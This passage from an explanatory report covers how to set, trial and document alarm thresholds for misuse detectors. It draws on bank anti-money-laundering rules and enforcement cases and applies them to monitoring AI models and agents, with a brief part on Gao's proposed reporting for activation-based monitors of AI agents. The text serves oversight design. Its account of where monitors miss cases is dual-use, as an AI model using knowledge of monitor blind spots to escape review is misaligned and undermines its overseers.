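- It counts SARs, which are suspicions. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank examiners use, explains that the law protects banks from civil liability for the reports they file. Since failing to file can lead to a large fine, banks have a reason to file when in doubt, which makes the share look higher.
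- It can serve mainly to cut the number of alerts. HKMA's *Transaction Monitoring, Screening and Suspicious Transaction Reporting* (2023) presents it as a way to reduce false positives, although it also tells banks to consider false negatives. A bank with that goal might test thoroughly above the line and only briefly below it.
- Staff may choose the cases by judgment. OCC's *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook from the US supervisor of national banks, describes judgmental sampling as "not statistically based", so a bank can't use such a sample to estimate the total number of misses.

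Supervisors require banks to justify their thresholds in writing. Under the FFIEC manual, managers should document each threshold, explain why it suits the bank's risks and test it periodically, and someone independent should validate the system. In its *Consent Order* (2024), the OCC found a "systemic failure" by Bank of America to set appropriate thresholds for investigating alerts. The bank neither admitted nor denied the finding. The order requires a documented method for setting and adjusting thresholds. After each independent validation, the bank's board must receive a written list of every instance in which a faulty threshold let suspicious activity escape review.

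The rules for newer kinds of detector are less clear. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026, recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it after launch. But the guidance isn't enforceable, and it excludes simple rule-based systems and generative AI. A bank that used a language model to find suspicious payments would therefore have to decide which of these principles to apply, though it would still have to follow anti-money-laundering law.

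### Trying a new threshold silently

Operators can revise a threshold in six steps:

1. Start a review on a fixed date, or earlier if something important changes.
2. Write down which estimate has changed, which new threshold to try, and what result would justify the switch.
3. Run the new threshold silently beside the old one.
4. Read a random sample of the cases on which the two thresholds disagree.
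5. If the result favours a switch, confirm it with a second sample.
6. Have someone independent approve the change, and keep the old threshold ready in case it has to return.

The banks that HKMA examined review their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also review them after a surge in alerts, a new product or a new method of laundering. For AI monitoring, each new version of the detector or the monitored model should also trigger a review, because developers release new models so often that an annual review would usually come too late.

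In a silent trial, the software acts only on the old threshold but records what the new one would have done, so users aren't affected. Thresholds A and B give different results on 9,040 conversations a day, and reviewers need to sample only those if operators are considering a move from B to A. If the detector is also new, each detector will flag some conversations that the other passes, and reviewers should sample both groups.

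The operators should fix the new threshold before the trial begins. PinSieve's developers choose thresholds on one month's data and then freeze them for the next month, so they don't test a threshold on the data they used to choose it. A silent trial still can't show how misusers will adapt to the new threshold or how reviewers will cope with the extra alerts.

A rule set in advance also makes operators less likely to react to noise. At a cost ratio of 100, moving from B to A is worthwhile if more than about ten in 1,000 conversations that score between them are misuse. The true figure in the worked example is 4.4, but 95% of samples of 1,000 would contain between one and eight cases, so a rise from two to six is little evidence that misuse has increased. If the operators switch only when they find at least ten cases, they have a 1.5% chance of switching by mistake in any one month and a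 17% chance over a year of monthly samples. Requiring a second sample that also contains at least ten cases reduces the yearly chance to about 0.3%.

This caution also delays justified changes. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* tests a similar procedure for choosing between models. The procedure keeps regular audits, briefly checks more cases after a surprising result, and tests a switch before keeping it. With at most 100 labelled cases, it recovered only 64% to 80% of the time within ten batches of data, depending on which change it faced. If a miss could be catastrophic, operators may prefer to lower the threshold immediately and let the change expire on a set date unless the second sample supports it.

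After raising a threshold, operators should keep sampling the band they have stopped reviewing. A team that moved from threshold B to C could read 25 conversations a day from the 960 between the two thresholds. At the usual rate of misuse, it would find one or two cases a day, so it would notice within weeks if moving back to B became worthwhile.

Someone who doesn't benefit from a threshold change should approve it. Under the FFIEC manual, changes generally need approval from the compliance officer or senior management, and one Hong Kong bank uses a committee with members from compliance, technology, operations and business. Seniority alone was not a safeguard at U.S. Bank, where the chief compliance officer removed references to the alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The manager of the monitoring software wrote its validation himself and had a colleague sign it. FinCEN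 later penalised one of the bank's officials personally, after finding that two subordinates had warned him about the caps.

Neither the person who pays for reviewers nor the person whose product launch depends on fewer alarms should decide alone whether to change the threshold. The board should receive samples from below the threshold even when no one has proposed a change.

### What a threshold report should contain

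Anyone who has to rely on a detector should ask for a short report on its threshold. For threshold B, it might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm unit and action | One conversation, which a reviewer then reads |
| Clean sample | 10,000 harmless conversations from last month, kept out of training |
| Realised false-alarm rate | 0.100% over 30 days (95% interval 0.099% to 0.101%) |
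| Estimated misses | 36 a day between A and B (10 to 92), and no useful estimate below A |
| Assumed cost ratio | 100, with B the best candidate from 15 to 225 |
| Review load | 1,140 alerts a day, or about 17 analysts |
| Date and versions | When the operators set the threshold, for which detector and model, and when they will review it |

The entries for false alarms are much more precise than those for misses because reviewers read every alarm but only a few of the other conversations. The interval for false alarms covers only chance variation, not reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers fail to recognise some of the misuse they read, they will count it as false alarms. At B, this hardly changes the false-alarm rate, but if reviewers failed to recognise 12% of the 140 detections, the count of detections would be about 17 a day too low.

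The report should also include results at neighbouring thresholds. Dhyani and Mukherjea (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry*, warn that results at a single threshold can be fragile. They tried a wide range and chose a threshold around which small changes had little effect on the results. This stability makes a result more trustworthy, but it doesn't necessarily mean the detector performs well. None of their six detectors caught more than six of the 18 test anomalies.

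Gao proposes a longer list for monitors of AI agents. It adds what the monitor predicts, whether it does so before the agent acts, what other information was visible then, and which simpler detector the developers compared it with. He also separates three claims developers might make: that a model's activations contain a useful signal, that the signal improves on visible information, and that an alarm based on it works within a stated limit. None of his four tests supported the third claim.

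Companies publish much less than this about their misuse detectors. Anthropic stated that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure counts alarms by session and puts an upper limit on false alarms, but it comes with no estimate of misses and no cost ratio. If a company hasn't measured its misses, the report should state that, because readers can mistake a blank entry for zero.
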